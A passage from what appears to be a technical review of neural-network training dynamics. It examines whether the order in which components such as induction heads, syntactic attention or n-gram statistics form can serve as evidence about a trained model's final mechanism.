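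As long as the first layer stays near zero, the last layer converges to the best prediction that a weighted sum of the visible tokens can give, which uses only pair statistics. What happens next depends on the error that this prediction leaves. Suppose the first layer has only tiny weights $\epsilon_k$ that connect each position to itself. They change in proportion to

$$\epsilon_k\,a_k\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(x_0 - \sum_j a_j x_j\Big)\,x_k^2\Big]$$

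The bracket contains the remaining error, so the first layer starts to grow where that error correlates with a product of visible tokens, provided the sign is right. Gaussian data has no such correlation, and even a slight penalty on large weights returns the first layer to zero.

Rende and colleagues point out that this analysis treats tokens as single numbers and doesn't predict how long each stage lasts. It also relies on pairs of tokens being informative. In the XOR example with three fair coins, the hidden coin is uncorrelated with each of the others, so $\mathbb{E}[x_0 x_j]$ is zero and the last layer no longer starts learning before the others. The backward order therefore results from skip connections, small starting weights and informative pairs, and a network without one of these might not learn in that order.

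We can rule out that the network was using four-token interactions at the first plateau, because the loss was at the limit for pairs and the first layer hadn't moved. But the early mechanism wasn't simply discarded later, as the unigram solution was in the Markov-chain task. The last layer's weights became part of the computation that captured triples and then groups of four.

### Acting earlier without forming earlier

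These results show that a component that acts earlier in the computation need not form earlier in training, so processing order alone can't exclude a mechanism. Someone relying on that order would argue that layer 2 needs what layer 1 supplies, so anything layer 2 learns before layer 1 has formed can't belong to a mechanism that uses both. Applying this reasoning to the output matrix in Bietti and colleagues' network would wrongly exclude the induction circuit.

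The processing order still limits when a complete mechanism can work. An induction circuit can't predict anything until all its parts are in place, whichever part the network learned first.

In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, previous-token heads strengthened before induction heads. This doesn't necessarily contradict the backward order, because the researchers were measuring behaviour that depends on both layers. Edelman and colleagues warn that a second layer with nearly its final weights can still show very different attention if the first layer isn't ready. An induction head can't attend to the right token until the first layer has recorded each token's predecessor, so its attention pattern will appear late even if its own weights formed early. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the heads had begun to connect with each other well before either kind showed its attention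 pattern. Researchers who date components by attention patterns may therefore find something close to the processing order, whatever order the weights formed in.

### Abstract categories before local ones

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found that small transformers learned the most abstract categories of an artificial grammar before the more specific ones. This seems at first to contradict the rule that networks learn simple statistics first.

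Every string in the grammar has the form M N P Q, where each letter stands for a category of 40 tokens. An extra token from a fifth category comes before or after the string, so that the network can't rely on fixed positions. The categories also have subdivisions. N splits into N1 and N2, and both P and Q split in the same way and then again into quarters, P11 to P22 and Q11 to Q22. The grammar allows only four patterns:

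- M N1 P11 Q11
- M N1 P12 Q12
- M N2 P21 Q21
- M N2 P22 Q22

At the global level, some Q token follows a P token. At the middle level, that Q token must come from the matching half of Q, and at the local level it must come from the matching quarter.

Wang and colleagues trained 100 one-layer transformers on 95% of the possible strings and tested them on held-out strings. At the position of the Q token, they added up the probability the network gave to all of Q (the global score), to the correct half (the middle score) and to the correct quarter (the local score). A network that had learned only the global rule would score 100%, 50% and 25%. On average, the global score rose first, then the middle score, then the local score. The order was the same in six versions of the grammar that rearranged M, N and P. In a separate model whose token representations they plotted, the global categories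 were distinct by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000.

The scores can't come out in the opposite order, because the correct quarter is part of the correct half, which is part of Q. A network that learned the local rules first would raise all three scores together. So the evidence for global learning is the gap between the curves and the mistakes the networks made. In one model at step 15,000, the 40 most probable tokens after a P11 token were all from Q, but the quarters were mixed, with some Q12 tokens ranked above some Q11 tokens even though no Q12 token had followed a P11 token in training.

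This doesn't contradict the distributional simplicity bias (DSB), which concerns how many variables a statistic involves. A single P token determines which quarter of Q comes next, so the local rule is a relation between two tokens. The middle and global rules are too, and all three remain so in the versions where P and Q aren't neighbours. DSB predicts that networks will learn relations between two tokens before relations among three, but not which two-token relations they will learn first. Testing DSB would require a grammar where the general rule depends on a combination of several tokens and the specific rule on only one.

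The study concerns how finely a network divides tokens into categories, and frequency may explain the learning order it found. "P then Q" occurs in every string of the original grammar, "P1 then Q1" in half of them and "P11 then Q11" in a quarter. A general pattern is at least as common as any special case of it, just as a short n-gram is at least as common as any longer one that contains it.

It is also unclear whether the networks had formed abstract categories at that stage. Tokens from all four quarters of Q appear three places after each M token, so a network could mix up the quarters in the same way if it had only stored which individual tokens appear there and had no category for M or Q.

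A follow-up used larger models and different grammars. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured how many bits a network needed to encode six-token strings of the form A B C D E, with an extra token at either end. Each category had ten tokens. A network that assigns equal probability to all 60 tokens needs 35.4 bits per string. One that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training data, needs

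$$1 + 6\log_2 10 \approx 20.9 \text{ bits}$$

Any network that needs fewer than 20.9 bits for the training strings must have memorised something about them. In three networks of different sizes, the number of bits first fell towards 20.9 for both training and held-out strings. In the two larger networks, it then kept falling for training strings but rose for held-out ones. These two networks generalised first and memorised later, whereas the networks that learned modular addition memorised first. The order therefore depends on the task, and can't by itself rule out either memorisation or generalisation as the finished network's mechanism.

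Wang and colleagues interpret the early stage as the formation of categories, but DSB describes the result at least as well. A table of which tokens follow which would bring both training and held-out strings close to 20.9 bits, because nearly every allowed pair must have occurred in training. Only the particular combination of five tokens distinguishes a training string from a held-out one. So the networks learned pair statistics first and high-order statistics last.

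In another of their grammars, where N tokens follow M tokens, they tested the network on artificial tokens that lay between the real ones in its representation space. Early in training, the largest network predicted N after an artificial token at the centre of the M tokens. By the end of training it no longer did, although it still gave N a high probability after real M tokens. Someone who tested only real tokens could have missed most of this change in mechanism.

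### Memorisers that seem to learn classes first

Evidence from natural language also supports the claim that abstraction comes first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied how GPT-2 small learned what kind of noun follows a verb. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" tend to take recipients after "to", while verbs such as "go" and "walk" tend to take places. They compared the model's next-word predictions for 71 such verbs across some 450 checkpoints. The predictions separated the two classes about 50 steps before they began to differ noticeably between verbs in the same class. In a second comparison, between 16 verbs such as "meet" and 16 such as "spray", the two changes came at the same time.

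As a control, Jian and Manning built a learner that only counts which words occur with each verb. In that learner, differences between individual verbs appeared before the classes separated. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that a memoriser lacks.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a memoriser can produce either order. Their simulated learners estimate each verb's distribution only from that verb's own observations, so they have no classes and nothing they learn about one verb affects another. After $n$ observations, the estimated probability of word $t$ is

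$$\hat P(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

where $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, here 1,000, and $k$ controls how little each observation matters. After a single observation, the word observed gets a probability of about 0.5 if $k$ is 0.001, but only 0.002 if $k$ is 1.

When $k$ was 0.1 or below, individual differences came first in at least 98% of runs. When $k$ was 1, classes came first in 70% of runs and individual differences in 17%, and most of the rest were ties. In a version with no random noise, classes came first in 85% of runs.

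This happens because of how the test defines the two events. Classes count as separate once distances between classes are consistently larger than distances within them, even if both are small. Verbs within a class count as different only once their average distance passes a fixed threshold. A learner that changes its estimates slowly and smoothly will usually separate the classes first, but one that changes them a lot after each observation will pass the fixed threshold almost immediately, because two verbs will rarely have occurred with the same words.

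The observed order is poor evidence for abstract classes over a memoriser with $k$ at 1. Even if a learner with abstract classes always separated the classes first, this memoriser would do so 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The ratio would be very large against a memoriser with a small $k$, which the counting control resembled. Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser, and their verbs have invented distributions. They also doubt that a network's knowledge of a verb's class can be separated from its knowledge of the verb, since part of what makes "give" distinctive is what it shares with "sell".

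An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of learner by training a model on new facts about how "give" behaves. A pure memoriser's predictions for "sell" would stay the same, while a model that shares information between verbs would change its predictions for both verbs.

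## Experiments that skip, delay or suppress a stage

When one stage of training regularly comes before another, the later stage may depend on the earlier one, or it may just take longer to learn. Both explanations predict the same order, so researchers have to change the training, not just observe more runs, to tell them apart. In the imaginary photograph network, they could remove the brightness differences between faces and landscapes, so that the brightness comparison never develops, and check whether an eye detector still forms.

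If an eye detector never forms without the brightness stage, that stage may be a prerequisite for it. If the detector forms sooner or works better than usual, the two stages compete, perhaps because early success with brightness leaves little error for an eye detector to reduce. If it forms much as before, the brightness stage is skippable. Only a prerequisite supports an exclusion argument. A single eye detector that forms without the brightness stage shows that the stage isn't a prerequisite. If no detector forms, the result is harder to interpret, because the intervention may have damaged something else that the detector needed.

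Switching off part of a finished network tests whether the network needs that part to run, but not whether it needed the part to learn, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. For example, some neurons respond to only one class of input. By controlling these neurons during training, researchers found that networks need them only briefly, early on. A stage can therefore be necessary for learning even if the finished mechanism uses nothing it produced.

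### Supplying word frequencies in advance

Language models usually spend their first few hundred or few thousand updates learning to predict words by frequency alone. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022), Meister and colleagues gave translation models this knowledge before training began. The last layer of such a model computes

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) \propto e^{u_w \cdot h} \times e^{b_w}$$

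Here $h$ is the vector that the rest of the network produces from the context, $u_w$ is a learned vector for word $w$, and the bias $b_w$ is a learned number that does not depend on the context. Researchers normally start all the biases at zero or leave them out. Meister and colleagues instead start each one at the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training data. If "the" makes up 5% of that data and the context favours no word over any other, the model gives "the" a probability of 5% before its first update.

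They compared this start with the usual ones on six translation data sets, using five random seeds for each. The models that started with word frequencies translated better early in training on five of the six data sets. When training finished, they did about as well as the others or better, also on five of the six.

Translation models therefore don't have to learn word frequencies through training before they can learn to use context. But these models had the frequencies from the start, so the experiment can't show that a model could learn to use context without them. The Markov-chain tasks come closer to showing that, because networks learned the bigram solution faster when token frequencies were useless. In those tasks, the unigram stage seems both to be skippable and to slow learning of the bigram solution. But a head start doesn't always remove a stage, since the image network pretrained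 on ImageNet still learned low-order statistics first.

Skipping the stage also changed where the finished models stored word frequencies. In models that started with zero biases, the biases barely moved during training, so these models must have stored the frequencies in other weights. Meister and colleagues checked this by removing the biases from finished models. The models that had started with zero biases still tended to give common words more probability when those words were correct. In the models that had started with word frequencies in their biases, this tendency appeared to reverse, which suggests that the biases supplied the frequencies and the other weights had specialised in context. Two models can translate about equally well with different mechanisms for word frequency, and a model's starting weights are better evidence of its mechanism than the order in which it learned.

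Meister and colleagues tested only translation. They suggest also starting models with bigram or trigram statistics, which would test whether models can skip those stages as well.

### Grammar and attention in BERT

Chen, Saphra and colleagues studied a stage that does look like a prerequisite. They trained BERT, a model that predicts hidden words. During training, some of its attention heads start to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun or a verb and its object, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often the word that head attended to most was the correct partner.

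This score jumped at about step 20,000, and the model's loss fell steeply over the next 10,000 steps. Soon after the jump, the model also began to improve rapidly on BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

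That order suggests that syntactic attention makes the grammatical improvement possible. A comparison of 25 finished BERT models with different random seeds gave no such indication, because the models with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. To find out whether one depends on the other, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

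The sum covers every pair of grammatically related words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. Setting $\lambda$ to zero partway through training ends the intervention. These are the averages over three runs of each kind:

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar at step 300,000 |
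|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the penalty stayed on, grammar never improved sharply. When the researchers moved the jump in syntactic attention to other points in training, the grammatical improvement still came after it. This is much better evidence that the improvement depends on syntactic attention than the original order alone, because if the timing had been a coincidence, moving the jump shouldn't have moved the improvement too.

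The experiment does not show that a model cannot learn grammar without syntactic attention. The penalised models were right on 62 to 67% of the pairs, well above chance, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammatical knowledge. Each gap between the penalised and ordinary models is only about twice its standard error. The penalty may also have suppressed more than intended. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the penalised models attended less to nearby words in general. The prerequisite could therefore be attention to nearby words, whether or not they are grammatically related. Chen and colleagues allow that a structure closely associated with the one they measured might be responsible.

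### A stage that also competes

Under the penalty, the loss started to fall steeply at about step 6,000, much earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues argue that the model was learning a different strategy based on the general content of a long passage. To test this, they gave the model short fragments of text with one word hidden. It improved first on the longest fragments and then on successively shorter ones. The usual progression of n-grams would lead someone to expect the opposite order, although this test measures accuracy on fragments, not similarity to n-gram predictors. For these runs, it would have been wrong to argue that a model can't use long contexts before it has mastered short ones.

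If the two strategies compete, briefly suppressing syntactic attention might help the model. A 3,000-step penalty made the jump in syntactic attention earlier and larger, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower than in ordinary training. By step 300,000 the advantage had disappeared. Ending the penalty at around step 6,000, in the middle of the transition to the other strategy, produced the worst models on every measure. With a much longer penalty, the jump in syntactic attention never occurred, but overall quality suffered less than when the penalty ended mid-transition.

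So the same stage can be a prerequisite for one ability, compete with another and be nearly irrelevant to a third. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which models are trained further before being tested, the models penalised throughout scored 0.69 at step 100,000 but 0.73 at step 300,000, compared with 0.74 for ordinary models. *Position* cites this work as confirmation that syntactic structure leads to grammatical ability. That seems fair for BLiMP, but the work gives no reason to rule out a mechanism for language understanding in general on the grounds that syntactic attention formed late.

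### What an induction head waits for

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, instead supplied parts of a mechanism from the first training step and observed how quickly the network learned the rest. Their network was a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters, and the network must predict its label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the network has to look up the answer in the current one.

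At first the network learned only to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, so it was right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The circuit performs three operations. The first layer records which character came before each label. The second layer matches the repeated character to one of these records and copies the label.

A one-number version of an example that Singh and colleagues use shows why the plateau occurs. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be how well the network does each job, and suppose it succeeds when their product is 1. With the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

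$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and the other two in the same way. If all three start at 0.1, they need about 9.5 units of time to reach 0.9. They spend the first 5 units growing to 0.2, when the product is still only 0.008 and the error has hardly changed. If someone holds $b$ and $c$ at 1, the rate for $a$ becomes $1-a$. It then reaches 0.9 in 2.2 units, and the error falls smoothly from the start.

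Singh and colleagues did the same with the real network by fixing chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training, which they call clamping:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Nearly everything | Much as with nothing supplied |
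| The whole first-layer job | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first-layer job and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer job and copying | Matching | Fairly smoothly |
| The first-layer job and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

No single job accounts for the delay. The network learns each one easily when the other two are in place, and learns the others more slowly when one is missing. The complete circuit needs all three, but this doesn't mean the network must finish them in a particular order. In the character-pair task of Bietti and colleagues, by contrast, the attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix stayed frozen.

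The data also affected which job caused the delay. More kinds of character made matching slower to learn but didn't affect copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Someone arguing that an induction circuit couldn't have formed by a certain step would have to know how varied the data were in both characters and labels.

Saved checkpoints would have been misleading about these dependencies. When Singh and colleagues substituted perfect matching into checkpoints from ordinary training, copying seemed to appear suddenly. In the clamped run, with matching already in place, copying developed smoothly. Checkpoints can therefore show when a component formed, but it may have formed late or abruptly because it depends on other components that had not formed yet.

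One problem with clamping is that it gave the second layer its information in a cleaner form than a real first layer does, which makes learning easier. But when the researchers forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. When they instead froze a finished first layer in place, the rest of the network learned quickly if that layer came from a run with the same random start, and more slowly if it came from a run with a different one. So even a kind of component that the network needs may fail to help, because it represents information in a form that the rest of the network can't easily use.

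Most of the induction heads were unnecessary. The finished network had several, and without its strongest head it was still about 98% accurate. Singh and colleagues then trained networks with only one working head in the second layer. Each of the eight heads learned the task by itself, somewhat later than the full network did. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. The head that emerged second in the full network was one of the slowest to learn alone, so the order in which heads appear doesn't show how easily each could have formed.

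*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe the training of a small transformer. Three of them make up the induction head. When only those three could change, the head formed slightly sooner than usual, so it didn't depend on changes in the other 16.

### More simple data, or a smaller network

Researchers can also change how much simple data a network receives. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains. The best predictions use bigrams for order-1 chains and tetragrams, or four-token patterns, for order-3 chains, where each token depends on the previous three. After training, the networks could identify which kind of chain a new sequence came from and use the matching statistics.

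The researchers varied the share of order-1 sequences from 10% to 90%. Networks learned to use bigrams on order-1 sequences even when those sequences were rare. As the share grew, the networks took longer to learn tetragrams, and at high shares they tended to make bigram-like predictions on order-3 sequences too.

Dilution could explain this result as well as competition could. Each training step uses 32 sequences, so a step contains an average of 3.2 complex sequences when 90% are simple, compared with 28.8 when 10% are simple. Deora and colleagues found that increasing the batch to 64 sequences, which doubles the number of complex ones without changing the proportions, partly made up for the delay. That points towards dilution, though larger batches also make each update less noisy. A cleaner test of competition would keep the number of complex sequences fixed and add simple ones.

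Networks trained only on order-3 chains didn't learn to use bigrams when they later received order-1 sequences. Edelman and colleagues found that a network trained on order-2 chains passed through a bigram stage before using trigrams. A network may therefore use a simple statistic for a while during training but end up unable to use it on sequences where it would work best. The networks trained on the mixture kept both abilities because both remained useful on their training data.

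In a separate task, Deora and colleagues controlled the order of learning directly. The network had to infer a linear rule from examples, and the rule used either 10 or all 20 of the input numbers. When training began with rules that used only five numbers and gradually moved to rules that used more, the network learned to handle the 10-number rules much sooner than when it received both the 10-number and 20-number rules from the start. It eventually learned them either way, so the easy stage wasn't necessary. Chen and colleagues suspect that an easy start can harm large language models, because simple data encourage simple strategies that help early in training but interfere with later learning.

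A transformer with six layers, six heads per layer and an embedding of 30 numbers learned bigrams but not tetragrams. With every larger embedding the researchers tried, the network learned both, and larger networks learned both sooner. The small network's failure suggests a limit on what a network of that size can learn, but it isn't evidence about whether bigrams must come before tetragrams. Such a limit could rule out a tetragram mechanism without any knowledge of the network's training history. However, a failed training run is weaker evidence of a limit than a proof that the network lacks the capacity.

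### Larger language models

Experiments on larger models have concentrated on induction heads. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer architecture so that it did part of the induction circuit's work. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in the way that normally takes two layers, and deeper models learned it sooner. A network thus doesn't need to develop a previous-token head if its architecture already does that head's job. This fits the case for defining mechanisms by their jobs, because the job was still necessary without the head.

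Changing the training signal is more practical for a large model than fixing its activations. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes earlier work on a language model with 3 million parameters, in which giving some tokens more or less weight in the loss could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. The paper applies a related method to models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, leaving selected tokens out of the loss so that copying from earlier in the text no longer lowers it. The aim is to find out how more abstract learning from examples, where the answer can't be copied from the text, develops in relation to the induction circuit. If a model learned such tasks without forming induction heads, the heads couldn't be a prerequisite. If it failed, the cause could be either the missing heads or the reduced training signal from leaving out so many tokens.

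Reaching a stage earlier doesn't always make the finished model better either. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the final loss neither steadily rises nor steadily falls as induction heads emerge later. If early induction heads just gave a model more time to build on them, earlier emergence should go with a lower final loss. But this is a correlation, and whatever changes when the heads emerge may also affect the loss in other ways.

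### A prerequisite of one mechanism but not its rival

Even a true prerequisite can help to choose between two candidate mechanisms only if just one of them needs it. Chen and colleagues measured a behaviour, BERT's accuracy on grammar. If BERT can't reach normal accuracy by any route without syntactic attention, every candidate mechanism for that accuracy needs it, and finding that syntactic attention came first would favour none of them.

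Freezing the output matrix in Bietti and colleagues' network gave the kind of result an exclusion argument requires, because the induction circuit needs that matrix and a stored table of character pairs doesn't. Nobody has yet shown that a particular mechanism in a large language model depends on a component in this way.

The penalised BERT models got 62 to 67% of the grammar pairs right with little syntactic attention, so they must contain some other mechanism. If researchers identified it in these models, they could check whether ordinary BERT models also have it before step 20,000, and whether they still use it after syntactic attention has formed.

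## Whether the same order leads to the same mechanism in repeated runs

Even when researchers can't show that a mechanism has a prerequisite of its own, they can ask how often it develops. If they know a network's learning order, the figure they need is $P(M \mid O)$, the share of runs with order $O$ that end with mechanism $M$. It is part of the mechanism's overall frequency:

$$P(M) = P(M \mid O)\,P(O) + P(M \mid \text{not } O)\,P(\text{not } O)$$

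Language models learn n-grams in almost the same order regardless of seed or architecture, so the probability $P(O)$ that a run follows this order is close to 1. If 95% of runs follow $O$, a mechanism's frequency among those runs differs from its frequency among all runs by at most five percentage points. Researchers who know that a network followed the usual order therefore learn little about which mechanism it contains beyond how common each mechanism is among all runs.

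To estimate $P(M \mid O)$, researchers would train many networks, record each one's learning order, and identify its final mechanism with a test that doesn't use its training history. They would then calculate the share of networks with order $O$ that end with mechanism $M$. The runs should match whatever the researchers know about the network they care about and vary in everything else, including the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers also need a fairly large number of runs with order $O$, because if 10 of 20 end with $M$, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

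### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) came close to collecting this kind of evidence in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, like "(())", and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. To find out which rule each network followed, they tested it on 1,000 strings such as "))((", which the counting rule accepts because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the nesting rule rejects because they are badly nested.

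The networks had one, two or three layers, and all of them classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. Of the 90 one-layer networks, 72 learned to count and 18 judged the badly nested strings by their first symbol, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. None learned to check nesting. The first-symbol rule alone would be right on only 75% of ordinary strings, so the 18 networks must also have contained a more accurate mechanism, which they didn't apply to the badly nested strings.

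What separated the two groups best was weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

| One-layer networks | Ended with first-symbol rule | Ended with counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | 18 | 12 |
| With weight decay | 0 | 60 |

Deeper networks were less predictable. Of the 90 with two layers, 15 rejected at least 90% of the badly nested strings, and about 2% leaned towards counting. Of the 90 with three layers, 13 rejected at least 90% and 20 rejected fewer than 10%. Changing the starting weights affected the outcome about as much as changing the order of the examples, and either change could shift a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

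Li and colleagues also tested the networks during training, and a majority of the one-layer networks seemed to go through a first-symbol phase. This fits the distributional simplicity bias. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the first symbol averages +1 in valid strings and 0 in invalid ones, so the class means differ. The total over a whole string averages zero in both classes, and only its square, a second-order statistic, differs between them.

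These figures allow a rough version of the calculation. A majority of 90 is at least 46, and it must include the 18 networks that ended with the first-symbol rule. Among networks that went through the phase, the share that kept the rule is therefore between

$$\frac{18}{90} = 20\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{18}{46} \approx 39\%$$

Without knowing about the phase, the estimate would be 20%. All 18 first-symbol networks went through the phase, as did between 28 and 72 of the 72 counting networks, so the likelihood ratio is between 1 and 2.6. The absence of weight decay is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 6, because all 18 first-symbol networks were trained without it but only 12 of the 72 counting networks were.

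The 20% also depends on how the researchers divided up their runs. They trained a third of the networks without weight decay. If they had trained two thirds that way, the same rates would have given about 40%. A particular network trained without weight decay should be compared with the 30 runs like it. The estimate for that network depends on how many of the 12 counting networks among those runs went through the phase, and that figure is missing. If all 12 did, the estimate stays at 60%. If six did, it rises to 18 out of 24, or 75%.

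The phase is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues inferred it mainly from scores of about 55% on the badly nested strings, which is what the first-symbol rule gives. They could check individual answers only at five saved checkpoints. One-layer networks with such scores there were almost always using the first symbol, but deeper networks sometimes had the same score without using that rule.

Exclusion arguments assume that a mechanism learned early persists. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule survives in a leftover circuit, which the finished network suppresses on ordinary strings but not on unusual ones. But with weight decay, no one-layer network still followed the rule at the end of training. Whether an early mechanism persists may therefore depend on a training setting that has no obvious connection with the task.

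The deeper networks could settle on counting while they were still mastering ordinary strings, but those that settled on nesting often did so long after mastering them. A deeper network that settled early would therefore be less likely to be checking nesting. However, only 53% of all the networks settled clearly on either rule. Many networks also rejected nearly all unfamiliar strings at the start of training, which gave them a high score for nesting before they had learned anything about it.

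Examining the finished network was more informative. Some attention heads distinguished the positions where a string had broken the nesting rule from those where it hadn't, even on ordinary strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% went on to reject more than half of the badly nested strings. But not all of these heads helped. When Li and colleagues removed the pattern by making attention uniform, networks whose heads always favoured the violations got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while networks whose heads switched between violations and non-violations depending on the last symbol got better. So two networks that follow the nesting rule can still differ in mechanism, and the counts of rules don't show how often each mechanism occurs with a particular learning order.

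### Two ways to add on a clock

In the bracket task, the different rules eventually give different answers. By contrast, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that reach the same answers by different algorithms. The networks learned to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, and many represented the numbers as points around a circle.

For example, on a clock face with 12 numbers, the Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between them and identifies the line through the centre that contains it. For 1 + 3, the midpoint lies towards 2, and for 7 + 9, which also gives 4, it lies towards 8. Both midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, which represents the answer 4. The Pizza algorithm fails for 11 + 5 because those numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every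 such line.

For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle $w$ apart, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

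Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. The first was how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. The second was how similarly the score responds to small changes in the representations of $a$ and $b$. The responses should be the same in Pizza, which uses only the midpoint of the two representations. This similarity was 99% in a typical Pizza network and 33% in a typical Clock network.

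They then trained networks whose attention ranged from uniform to normal. Among those that used circles, most learned Pizza when attention was close to uniform and Clock when it was close to normal. In wider networks, the crossover came closer to normal attention. But the settings didn't fully determine the algorithm. After several attempts, the researchers also found a very wide network with normal attention that had learned Pizza.

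These experiments show that comparing only two candidate mechanisms can leave out most networks. Clock and Pizza both use circles, but only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task did, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used arrangements that the researchers haven't fully analysed. Suppose someone calculated odds of 9 to 1 in favour of Clock over Pizza for one of these one-layer networks without checking whether it used circles. The probability of Clock would be about 31%, not 90%, because there would be only a 34% chance that the network used circles at all.

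Zhong and colleagues looked at the training history of individual runs but didn't compare learning orders across the two groups. In one network with normal attention, a pattern like Pizza's appeared early and gradually faded as Clock took over. If most Clock networks go through such a stage, an early Pizza-like pattern is hardly evidence for Pizza. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the measurements at several checkpoints of every run. The original project took 226 days of computing on a single graphics processor, though Zhong and colleagues expect that a replication would need much less.

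### Word order or sentence structure

In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis studied how training data affect which of two grammatical rules a network learns. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) to the front. Both rules produce every question in the training data, but given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

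The researchers trained networks from the same 50 random seeds on each version of the data, and all of them answered new questions of the familiar kind perfectly. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the data contained no sentences with a clause between the subject and its verb. Most learned it when they also practised copying statements with such a clause. With none in 50 runs, researchers can be fairly confident, without knowing a network's learning order, that the probability of the hierarchical rule on the simpler data is below about 6%.

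With mixed data, some runs settled on the linear rule and some on the hierarchical one, while others kept switching between them. The runs that settled scored close to either 0% or 100% on the unfamiliar questions. The outcome also depended on how many different structures appeared in the sentences for copying. With fewer than five, networks memorised them and didn't settle on either rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on a rule.

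Qin and colleagues tested the networks on the unfamiliar questions every 2,000 steps, so they recorded when networks began to follow each rule, but not when particular n-grams began to influence predictions. The overall loss and the accuracy on familiar questions changed in much the same way for every seed, even when seeds ended with different rules, so these usual learning curves couldn't have shown which rule a network was learning. An earlier study found that networks can switch from the linear rule to the hierarchical one late in training, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to competition between parts of the data. Without such competition, their networks learned one rule directly.

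The researchers identified the rules from the networks' answers, not their internals, so networks that follow the hierarchical rule might still find the main verb in different ways, just as networks that check nesting have different kinds of head.

### The same timing in different layers

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied when Pythia language models learn to work out the meaning of ambiguous words and which components are involved. For example, "lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". The researchers checked whether the distance between a model's representations of the word in the two sentences matched people's ratings of how closely related the meanings are. They also measured how strongly each attention head attended from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning ("marinated" or "friendly").

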